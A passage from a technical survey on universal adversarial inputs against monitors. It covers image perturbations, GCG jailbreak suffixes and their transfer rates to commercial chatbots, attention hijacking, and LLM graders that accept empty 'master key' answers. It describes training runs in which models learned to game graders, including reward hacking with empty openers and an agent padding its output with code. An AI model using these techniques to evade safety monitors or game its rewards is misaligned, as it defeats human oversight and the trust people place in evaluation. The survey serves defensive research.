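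Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that additions cannot fool is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This holds because, if no addition can change "flag" to "pass", the verdict itself is a feature that additions can raise but never lower. Requiring monotonicity therefore excludes no robust detector, but the result doesn't help a designer find the right features.

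### Rewording, removal and encoding

An attacker facing a monotone filter can still remove or disguise the suspicious features. Spammers were already breaking up telltale words with symbols and spaces when Lowd and Meek wrote. Malware authors can use a tool called a packer to compress or encrypt a program's contents, which hides the contents from any detector that doesn't run the program. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a simpler trick, in which the attacker calls a suspicious function by another name.

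Defenders can protect against some substitutions by counting functions that do the same job as one feature, so that swapping them doesn't change the detector's result. Incer and colleagues treat the use of any packer as a single feature, because an attacker can easily switch packers but usually has a reason to use one. This approach works only for substitutions the designer has thought of. Herzog and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover removal, disguise, or poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

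These options take a malware author more work than padding does, because the program must still work after the change. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to use harder methods is valuable in itself. The argument is weaker for text, since a spammer can usually make the same offer in different words.

### Word lists as monitors of language models

The experiments above used email and software, so applying their results to monitors of language models is an inference. A monitor that flags an agent's record whenever it contains a listed word is monotone, because nothing the agent adds can remove that word. The tidy last page that gets a record past a last-page monitor would not remove the flag. But a monitor that measures suspicious words per thousand words is not monotone, and an agent could lower the score by adding harmless text.

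Rewording is the greater problem, because a language model can describe the same plan in many ways without using a listed word. A language-model monitor can recognize a paraphrase, but added text could still lower the suspicion score it assigns. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier for this reason.

Simple rules can still beat models when a designer can specify the violation exactly. Xu's 20-line program, in effect a small-feature filter, outperformed nine language models at spotting leaked values of the wrong type.

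A company can combine the word list with the model by flagging any record that either one catches, as in Incer and colleagues' pair of classifiers. A record that contains a listed word is then flagged no matter what text is added to it, and the model may catch records reworded to avoid the list. Running the model only on records that contain a listed word would be cheaper, but the model would then never check the reworded ones.

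## Universal perturbations and universal jailbreak suffixes

Image classifiers and language models combine their input in far more complicated ways than an additive filter does. They also receive the whole input, so they are a test of whether universal additions depend on partial reading.

Researchers have found universal additions that work against both image classifiers and language models. For image classifiers, the addition is a faint pattern. For language models, it is a string of apparently meaningless text that gets the model to answer many different forbidden requests when added to the end of them. A model that refuses dangerous requests is partly a monitor of its own input, because it accepts a request by answering it and flags a request by refusing it. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, so it causes a false acceptance.

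### One pattern for most images

A universal pattern *v* has to change the labels of most images while staying within a size limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the share of labels it changes its fooling rate. They measured size in two ways, in separate sets of tests. One was the largest change to any color value, which they limited to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other was the length of *v* (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which they limited to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. People can hardly see changes this small.

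The search starts with a blank pattern and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the search moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across a decision boundary, the surface that separates images with one label from images with another. It adds that change to the pattern and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit. The search repeats this pass until the pattern changes the labels of the desired share of the sample.

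A change made for one image usually helps with the next, though nothing in this procedure guarantees it. Patterns built from 10,000 images fooled networks about as often on new images as on the ones in the sample. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 possible labels, still fooled the network GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

The table shows fooling rates on new images, with the limit of 10 on each color value.

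| Pattern built for | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on another network | Highest rate on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8% (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0% (VGG-F) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% (VGG-19) | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% (VGG-16) | 46.2% (VGG-F) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% (CaffeNet) | 73.1% (VGG-19) |
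| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) | 73.5% (VGG-16) |

On average, a pattern changed 84% of labels on the network it was made for and 52% on the others. These rates count every change of label, even one between two breeds of dog, so they are weak evidence of whether an attacker can get a particular wrong label. Most of the changed images received one of a few dominant labels, although the search did not target them.

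Retraining helped only a little. When the researchers trained VGG-F further on images with universal patterns, a newly built pattern fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. The rate rose to 80.0% after a second round, and more rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Retraining spam filters against good words had the same weakness.

### Directions that many images share

The simplest case is a monitor that flags an image *x* when **w**·*x* is above a threshold, where **w** is a list of weights with one weight for each color value. Suppose an attacker changes each value by ε, always in the direction that lowers the score. Then

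**w**·(*x* + *v*) = **w**·*x* − ε Σ |*wᵢ*|.

The perturbation lowers every image's score by the same amount, just as every message lost the same number of points under an additive spam filter. The score is a sum over all the color values, so changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large drop. If none of the weights is zero, the monitor uses all of its input, so universal perturbations can exist even when a monitor doesn't ignore any of the evidence.

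*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves a version for linear classifiers with many labels. There is a universal pattern whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of labels minus one. Random noise has to grow with the square root of the number of color values, and there are usually far more color values than labels. In the theorem, the attacker can either add or subtract the pattern, because a pattern that pushes some images over a flat boundary pushes the images on the other side further from it. Having this choice matters little to someone attacking a monitor, who only needs to move violations from "flag" to "accept".

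Deep networks have no single list of weights, but they behave similarly near each image. The smallest change that alters an image's label points straight at the nearest decision boundary. In their first study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these changes for many images on CaffeNet and found that they were mostly combinations of a small set of shared directions. A random pattern of length 2,000 built from the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same length drawn from all directions and 85% for the optimized universal pattern.

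The gap between 38% and 85% suggests that shared flat boundaries are only part of the explanation. The 2017 paper attributes much of the rest to curvature. A step parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but the same step crosses a boundary that bends around the image. The paper proves that small universal patterns exist whenever the boundaries near most images bend this way along the same directions.

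To test this, the researchers used 100 images to find the directions in which the decision boundary of a small network, LeNet, curves most, and drew random patterns from those directions. The patterns made the network misclassify nearly 85% of new images. Random noise would need to be five times as large to have the same effect. The original search needed at least 2,000 images to do as well.

This account also explains two earlier results. Different networks have some of the curved directions in common, which would let patterns transfer between them. The shared directions also contain many patterns, so a network that learns to resist some patterns remains vulnerable to others.

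### Patterns that outweigh the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, conclude that a universal pattern acts as the feature and the image as the noise. This explanation does not depend on the shape of the boundary. A network gives every possible label a score before it picks one, and the researchers compared the scores for an image alone, for a pattern alone, and for the two added together. With ordinary random noise of moderate strength, the combined scores stayed close to the image's scores, with a correlation of 0.91. With a universal pattern built to produce the label "sea lion", the combined scores followed the pattern's scores, and their correlation with the image's scores was close to zero.

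A second experiment is more persuasive than the main illustration, which uses one randomly chosen image on one network. If the image hardly matters, an attacker shouldn't need the network's training photographs. Zhang and colleagues built patterns from three collections of other photographs, and these patterns were almost as effective. Patterns built from blank white images or random noise did worse, so photographs don't affect these networks exactly as noise does.

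The dominance was weaker for universal patterns designed only to change the label, without a particular target. Patterns made for a single image did not dominate at all. They changed the label even though the image's own features stayed stronger in the combined scores, so dominance seems to be associated with universality in particular.

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined these features by cutting universal patterns into random patches and testing each patch by itself. The most effective patches, when magnified, looked like parts of the target, such as a bird or the head of a cat. The universal patterns also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them sideways or up and down, while patterns made for one image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

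Park and colleagues then trained new networks on images in which the added pattern was the only clue to the label, and tested them on ordinary photographs with ten possible labels. Networks trained on image-specific patterns labeled 74.5% of the photographs correctly, compared with 23.2% for networks trained on universal patterns. So universal patterns contain much less of the subtle statistical information that different networks learn to use, and they also transferred less well to other networks. When the researchers built each pattern to work on 16 images at once, accuracy in the same test was 34.3%, and with 256 images it was 19.1%. Making a pattern work on more inputs may therefore make it less likely to work on other models.

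In Zhang and colleagues' results, transfer between networks depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a specific wrong label or any wrong label. The "sea lion" pattern built for VGG-19 made that network label 75.6% of images as sea lions. The rate was 44.5% on the closely related VGG-16 but 0.01% on ResNet-152. Between unrelated networks, patterns never produced their target label more than 1.7% of the time, even though the same patterns changed between 35% and 60% of labels. A monitor with two verdicts is somewhere between these cases, because any change from "flag" is a success for the attacker, but there is only one other verdict to reach.

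The geometric and feature accounts may describe the same thing. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports a finding by Jetley and colleagues that the directions that make networks accurate also make them vulnerable. If a network responds strongly to a direction in every image, that direction would act as a dominant feature, and many boundaries would be close along it. If so, removing these directions would reduce accuracy, just as the monotone spam filter lost accuracy by excluding negative weights.

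### Image classifiers now

The fooling rates in the table are historical, since the networks all date from before 2017, but newer networks have the same weakness. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other, as more robust than the older convolutional networks. It also cites successful attacks on them, including one that targets the mechanism that relates those parts. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that researchers have extended universal patterns to systems that locate or outline objects. It also raises the concern that an attacker could put stickers on roadside structures without knowing what model a passing car uses. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies universal attacks to models that control robots.

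Defenses exist, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that hardly anyone used the best ones in practice, because they require extra computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and protect against only a narrowly defined kind of attack. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) still call such inputs "a fundamental obstacle" to robustness across images, text and other data.

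### One suffix for many requests

Text is harder to attack this way because the search can't change a word by a tiny amount and has to swap whole tokens. Earlier automatic searches against language models had mostly failed, and people wrote jailbreaks by hand.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has begun this way tends to continue. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works in steps. At each step, the program estimates from the model's internals which token swaps would help, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best.

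To make a suffix universal, the researchers scored each swap by its total effect over several requests. They started with one request and added the next once the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The search for image patterns similarly builds one pattern from many examples. To help the suffix transfer to other models, the researchers also added up the effect over several models.

When a suffix was built on 25 requests for a single model and then tested on 100 new requests to that model, it worked on 98% of them for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. An older search method reached 98% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2. Vicuna was evidently an easy target, so Llama-2 is the better test of the new method.

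The researchers then built a suffix using four open models and tested it on commercial models with 388 new requests. The last column of the table counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
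| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures describe models from 2023. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, well above its detailed results for GPT-4. The last column shows that most requests to GPT-3.5 had *some* suffix that worked, which is the weaker of the two statements in the three-check example. It doesn't measure universality in the sense of one input that passes most checks. The single suffix failed on more than half of the requests to every commercial model.

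For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers to each request and counted a success if any complied, so its rates are not quite comparable with those of the other models. A longer search did not always help, because after a point the suffixes kept improving on the models they were built for but got worse on the commercial ones.

### Poor transfer to some aligned models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the transfer test on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful answers compared with the request alone. The average increase was zero on Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β. All three were trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes built directly on such models didn't transfer reliably either, even between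 the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers did much worse. They refused many unsafe requests under normal conditions, but suffixes against them were quicker to find and usually worked on new kinds of request too. A model's refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an optimized suffix.

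On Llama2-13B-Chat, even suffixes built for that model added only 4 percentage points on average, which is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' 84% on the 7B version. Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones, some of which they reproduced, including transfer to GPT-3.5. But they chose a more varied set of requests, since 25 of those in the original benchmark contained the word "bomb", and a suffix will look more universal if the requests resemble each other. Meade and colleagues also used a trained classifier to recognize harmful answers, whereas the earlier work partly relied on matching phrases.

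Meade and colleagues show that this search doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes for preference-trained models, but they don't claim that no such suffixes exist. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models it studied, and uses suffixes from another source instead.

Ball and colleagues examined why some suffixes transfer. They built 10,000 suffixes for each of four small or older models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Their main tool is the refusal direction. A model represents its input internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and the refusal direction **r** is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If **a** is the activation for a request alone and **a**′ the activation with a suffix added, the suffix's "push" is

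**a**·**r** − **a**′·**r**.

Suffixes with a larger push worked on more requests, and requests that began with a lower **a**·**r** were easier to jailbreak. Similarity between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for and succeeded on others.

This looks much like an additive score, with **a**·**r** as the total and the suffix as the good words. The match is imperfect because the same suffix can push different requests by different amounts, and shifts in other directions also had some effect. Still, this is close to the geometric account of image patterns, in which one addition works on many inputs because they share a direction.

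Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen did to Llama.

### How a suffix captures attention

Something inside the model must still cause the push away from refusal. A language model computes the activation at each token partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens and weights some more than others. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens between the user's text and the answer mark the start of the model's turn. The information brought together up to the last of these tokens determines how the answer begins.

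*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) looked at the eight attention components that contribute most to the refusal direction. Adding an adversarial suffix shifted these components' attention from the harmful request to the suffix and sharply reduced their contribution to refusal. A random suffix had much less effect.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, connected this shift to universality. They built 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma2-2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. A suffix's universality score was the share of these requests on which it succeeded. Although they had built each suffix to work on only one request, most scored above 2%, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%.

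The researchers first blocked the flow of attention from the suffix to the template tokens, and nearly every jailbreak failed. Blocking the flow from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. When they then replaced the attention output at the template tokens in failed attacks with the output from successful attacks on the same request, most of the failed attacks worked. Together, the two tests show that this flow from the suffix to the template tokens causes the jailbreak.

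To measure how strongly a suffix captures attention, they used a dominance score. Let **Y** be the total that attention adds at the last template token and **Y**ₛ the part that comes from the suffix. The score is

*D* = (**Y**ₛ·**Y**) / (**Y**·**Y**).

The scores of all the pieces of text add up to 1, so a suffix with a score near 1 leaves little for the rest. GCG suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers (the successive stages of the model's computation), the suffix accounted for almost the entire total, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

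More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. The rank correlation between the two was strongest at layer 20, at 0.55. That accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so other factors also matter. The pattern held even among attacks that ended in refusal, so high dominance is unlikely to be just a by-product of success.

Changing the amount of capture changed the results in the expected direction. When the search also rewarded attention to the suffix, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. To reduce capture, the researchers weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links between the user's text and the template tokens to a tenth of their normal strength.

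| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in general-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The defense needs no training and works without identifying which part of the text is the suffix. But the suffixes in this test were built for unprotected models. Attackers who knew about the defense could search for suffixes that work against it, and some would probably succeed, judging by the history of image defenses. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that most of their detailed analysis concerns one small model and one family of attacks.

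### Do these models use only part of what they receive?

The linear monitor showed that universality does not *require* partial reading. Deep networks and language models may still be vulnerable to universal additions because they neglect much of their input when it matters. The attention results support this explanation, as do the image experiments in which the combined scores hardly depended on the photograph.

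A jailbroken model answers the request, though, so it must have processed it. A suffix optimized only to produce an agreeable first word might replace the request, for instance by asking for a joke, so Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that also made the model restate the request. The request evidently reaches the part of the computation that writes the answer, but it may not influence the decision whether to refuse.

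Other papers report similar findings. *HARC* (2026) finds that some layers represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and suggests that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the refusal direction stays active in the middle layers during jailbreaks, so those layers already carry some information about the request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer gradually instead of writing it from left to right. A classifier that read their internal states detected a harm-related signal whether the model went on to comply or refuse. The paper notes that this signal may partly reflect refusal, because some harmless requests that the model refused also scored high.

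These results suggest that the model fails to use available evidence about the request, just as Xu's monitors missed a leaked value that was in view. The proof about identical views doesn't apply, because harmful and harmless requests with the same suffix still produce different internal states in the model, and a better decision rule could tell them apart. This difference is also why the suppression defense can work, and why a separate classifier might catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

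The claim about neglect needs careful wording to be testable, because every classifier discards some information when it reduces a large input to a small verdict. Even the linear monitor could be said to "use only part" of an image, since it keeps only one total. A testable version must specify the neglected part and measure the neglect without looking at whether the attack succeeded. The dominance score does this because it comes from a single pass through the model before the answer begins.

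Highly universal suffixes that left the request with its normal influence at the template tokens would refute this version for language models. Handwritten jailbreaks can already succeed with much less attention capture, but that does not show that any one of them would work on most requests. A search that found suffixes as universal as before, against a model with the suppression in place, would also count against the attention account. A third test would compare suffixes that capture attention equally but push activations away from refusal by different amounts. If the push alone predicted which suffixes work on most requests, attention capture would be just one of several ways to produce that push.

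## Automated graders that accept empty answers

A language model used as a grader receives a question, a reference answer known to be correct and a candidate answer, and replies "yes" if the candidate matches the reference. It is a monitor that sees the whole of a short record and must catch wrong answers. Many graders accept a candidate answer that is just a single blank space, even though matching two answers should be far easier than solving the problem.

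A false acceptance does the most damage when the grader's verdict is used as a training reward. During this reinforcement learning, a model answers thousands of questions, gets 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, and becomes more likely to write whatever got a 1. Developers could use a simple program to check whether each answer matches the correct one, but it may be too literal to recognize that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same. A language model usually recognizes this. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that common matching programs were almost always right when they accepted an answer but rejected 14% of the correct ones.

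Huang and colleagues also combined the program and the model by having the model grade only the answers that the program had rejected. An answer then passes if either one accepts it. This recovers some correct answers that the program rejected, but it also passes every wrong answer that the model would accept.

### Ten responses that answer nothing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers that announce a solution without giving one. The researchers submitted each response as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, about 18,000 questions in all. Two benchmarks cover general subjects, and the other three cover math at increasing difficulty, from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) to MATH (high-school problems) to AIME (a competition for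 strong high-school students).

| Grader | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained for grading) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained for grading) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
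| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Each question with its reference answer is a separate check, so a response that passes on most questions is a universal input. Zhao and colleagues call all ten responses "master keys", but they worked more often on some graders than on others. Llama 3 70B accepted a blank space on 95.1% of AIME questions. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a response more than half the time only in their worst cases, and o1 never accepted one that often.

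### How training finds the weakness

Zhao and colleagues found the problem when a training run failed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and on 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were the same two-word opener. The grader marked about 90% of the answers correct.

Nobody had attacked this grader. Training works as a search, because the model tries many responses and repeats the ones that pay. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which empty response it will find first. If a model writes *N* answers per training step, a share *p* of them are a given empty response, and the grader accepts that response on a share *f* of questions, then the response earns about

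*N* × *p* × *f*

rewards per step. They call this number its exposure. With 256 answers per step, a response that the model writes 1% of the time and the grader accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92. That was also the lowest exposure of any response that took hold in their 36 main runs. Empty responses took hold in 12 of those runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest exposure. The response that the grader accepted most readily came first in only six.

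This happened only on hard questions. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that did better than the group. On a hard question, an accepted empty response is often the only success in its group, so the method reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy one.

Training with a weak grader does not always lead to collapse. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained model matched any of the 14 kinds of empty response that Lyu and colleagues studied, so they had to teach the model to write them before the runs began. Without that step, no empty response became common within 300 training steps. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the model collapsed without being taught empty responses first.

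### Ignoring the answer or solving the question

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the candidate answer. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this. As a partial test, they deleted the question from the grader's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. The grader became a partial monitor, but it worked much better for math. Deleting the question helps less in general subjects, where a grader often needs it to tell whether two answers agree. On one general benchmark, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

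Qwen2.5-72B must use the candidate answer at least some of the time, because it agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers. The simpler explanation that graders ignore the answer therefore can't be right as it stands. Qwen's verdicts also varied from one empty response to another. On AIME it accepted a one-word opener 90.9% of the time and the opener's Japanese translation 12.9% of the time. This variation also counts against the self-solving account, since a grader that only compared the reference with its own solution would treat all ten responses alike.

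Self-solving also requires a grader that can solve the problem. In the main test, general-purpose graders had to reply "yes" or "no" without writing out any working. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty responses to AIME problems, although it is a small model that could have solved very few of those problems without working.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let four graders write out their reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts. False acceptances rose in some cases and fell in others, and the researchers concluded that reasoning is not a reliable defense. The math results seem to follow a clearer pattern when arranged by difficulty.

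| Grader | Method | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Verdict only | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Written reasoning | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Verdict only | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Written reasoning | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict only | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Written reasoning | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
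| Qwen2.5-72B | Verdict only | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Written reasoning | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |

When graders reason in writing before they answer, every grader's false acceptance rate falls steeply as the problems get harder, as would its chance of solving them. The Llama graders' rates hardly depend on difficulty when they answer at once. So graders' solving the problems themselves probably explains many false acceptances when they reason first, but not most of those when they answer at once.

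Perhaps the second group responds to how well the reference fits the question, which can be judged without solving it. That would explain why deleting the question helped even on AIME. An experiment could test this guess by pairing an empty candidate with a reference that is plausible but wrong. A grader that solves the question should reject the pair, while one that responds to fit should often accept it.

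Later work confirms that graders draw on their own knowledge when they should rely on the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told graders to judge by the new ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. Graders often rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the grader's own answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on the same questions.

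### Training graders on truncated answers

To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained graders, which they called Master-RMs, on examples of empty answers. They added 20,000 new examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. To make the new examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write full solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task, and labeled it wrong. None of the ten test responses was among the new examples.

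The table compares three graders built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training as a grader | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| 160,000 graded answers (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 truncated answers (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

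Most of the improvement came before the truncated answers were added, though some of it may be due to the untrained grader's different prompt. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false acceptances with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Training a model to grade ordinary answers doesn't always help, though. Huang and colleagues trained a small grader that became more accurate than the model it started from but easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared the two models and found that the trained one was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted one meaningless symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will accept empty ones.

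Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that language models are likely to write and that turn a grader's "no" into "yes". They then retested Master-RM with a large pool of these strings. At least one string in the pool got past Master-RM on 9.6% of MATH questions, 8.9% of GSM8K questions and about 2% of questions in two other benchmarks. The figures for Multi-sub RM were nearly the same, so the truncated answers gave little extra protection against strings unlike the original ten. But no single string came close to working on every question, and when they appended the strings to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, Master-RM never accepted the answer. They had found the strings by searching against other models, and a search aimed at Master-RM might do better.

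General-purpose graders did far worse. For 22 of 24 combinations of grader and benchmark, more than 90% of questions had at least one string that worked, though, as with the jailbreak suffixes, that string could differ from question to question. The typical string worked on about 30% of questions, but Qwen3-30B accepted one ordinary conversational word alone as the answer to between 50% and 87% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Appending the strings to a wrong solution was much less effective than replacing the whole solution with them, and succeeded at most 23% of the time on the Qwen and Gemma graders.

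Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to reject strings from their pool, and its false acceptance rate on strings found with other model families fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. They also trained a small model ten times with each version of the grader. Five of the ten runs with the original grader collapsed, and none with the retrained one did. A new search found no string that the retrained grader accepted, though it used the same search method as before.

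The repair worked less well on Omni-Judge. After training on strings from its own model family, it still falsely accepted strings from other families about 32% of the time. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight in training cut that rate to 10%.

### Phrases that raise any text's score

Researchers found a related weakness in graders before anyone studied empty answers. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for a phrase that would raise a grader's score when added to any text. The grader scored texts from 1 to 5 without a reference text. They built the phrase one word at a time, each time adding the word that most increased the average score over a few dozen texts. A four-word phrase raised the average score given by FlanT5-xl, a small grader, from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies. Nearly every text with the phrase ranked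 first among the texts it competed with.

The phrases also worked on larger graders, including GPT-3.5, although they transferred better for dialogue than for summaries. Shorter phrases worked better on GPT-3.5, perhaps because longer ones were too closely fitted to FlanT5-xl.

When the grader instead chose the better of two texts, the phrases barely helped. Across four tests, the average probability that the altered text won rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can turn a single text into a kind of input that the grader handles badly and happens to score highly. In a comparison, the phrase has to work whatever the other text is. This protection depends on the grader reading both texts together. If it scored each one separately and then compared the scores, the phrase would help as much as before.

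Having graders compare answers proved less safe than it first seemed. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a single fixed response, unrelated to any instruction, achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a grader compares each answer with another model's. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that when irrelevant features that graders favor were added to answers, about 35% of comparisons reversed, but only 9% of absolute scores did.

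These results don't necessarily contradict Raina and colleagues, who used a different kind of addition and tested their comparison attacks on one small grader. Whether scoring or comparing texts is safer depends on the manipulation. A slight stylistic advantage can decide a close comparison without moving either text's score by a whole point, while an optimized phrase can raise a score sharply but may look odd beside a normal text.

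### Graders in 2026

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported how seven open graders treated 14 kinds of empty response to 471 math problems. The newest grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially only one kind. xVerify-0.5B, which is about a seventieth of the size and gives a verdict without any reasoning, accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of the problems, so a grader evidently doesn't need to be large to resist these responses. Huang and colleagues also found that graders that give only a verdict resisted such responses better than graders that write out their reasoning.

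These results cover only known responses and open models, so we can't infer from them how the strongest commercial graders behave or what a new search would find. Training can also produce more elaborate answers that fool a grader. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned during training to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the grader to accept wrong results. Adding a second check on the style of the output stopped this.

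Blocking empty responses one at a time works less well. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one response that the grader would have accepted, and each time the model learned another during training. For math, a program can instead reject any response that lacks a final answer in a marked place before the grader sees it. This excludes all 14 kinds of empty response, because none contains a final answer, but it also rejects some correct answers written in the wrong format. The grader then compares two actual answers, which six of the seven graders did with 93% to 99% accuracy. Essays and open-ended questions have no marked final answer that a program could check for.

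## Classifiers that read prompts and answers separately

Deleting the question from a grader's prompt largely stopped it from accepting empty answers to math problems. But a monitor that looks for dangerous information needs the question, because the same answer can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another. In Anthropic's 2025 system, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. In its successor, which Anthropic described in January 2026, a single classifier reads both together. Paid testers attacked both systems, so the results come close to a direct test of how much separate reading weakens a monitor.

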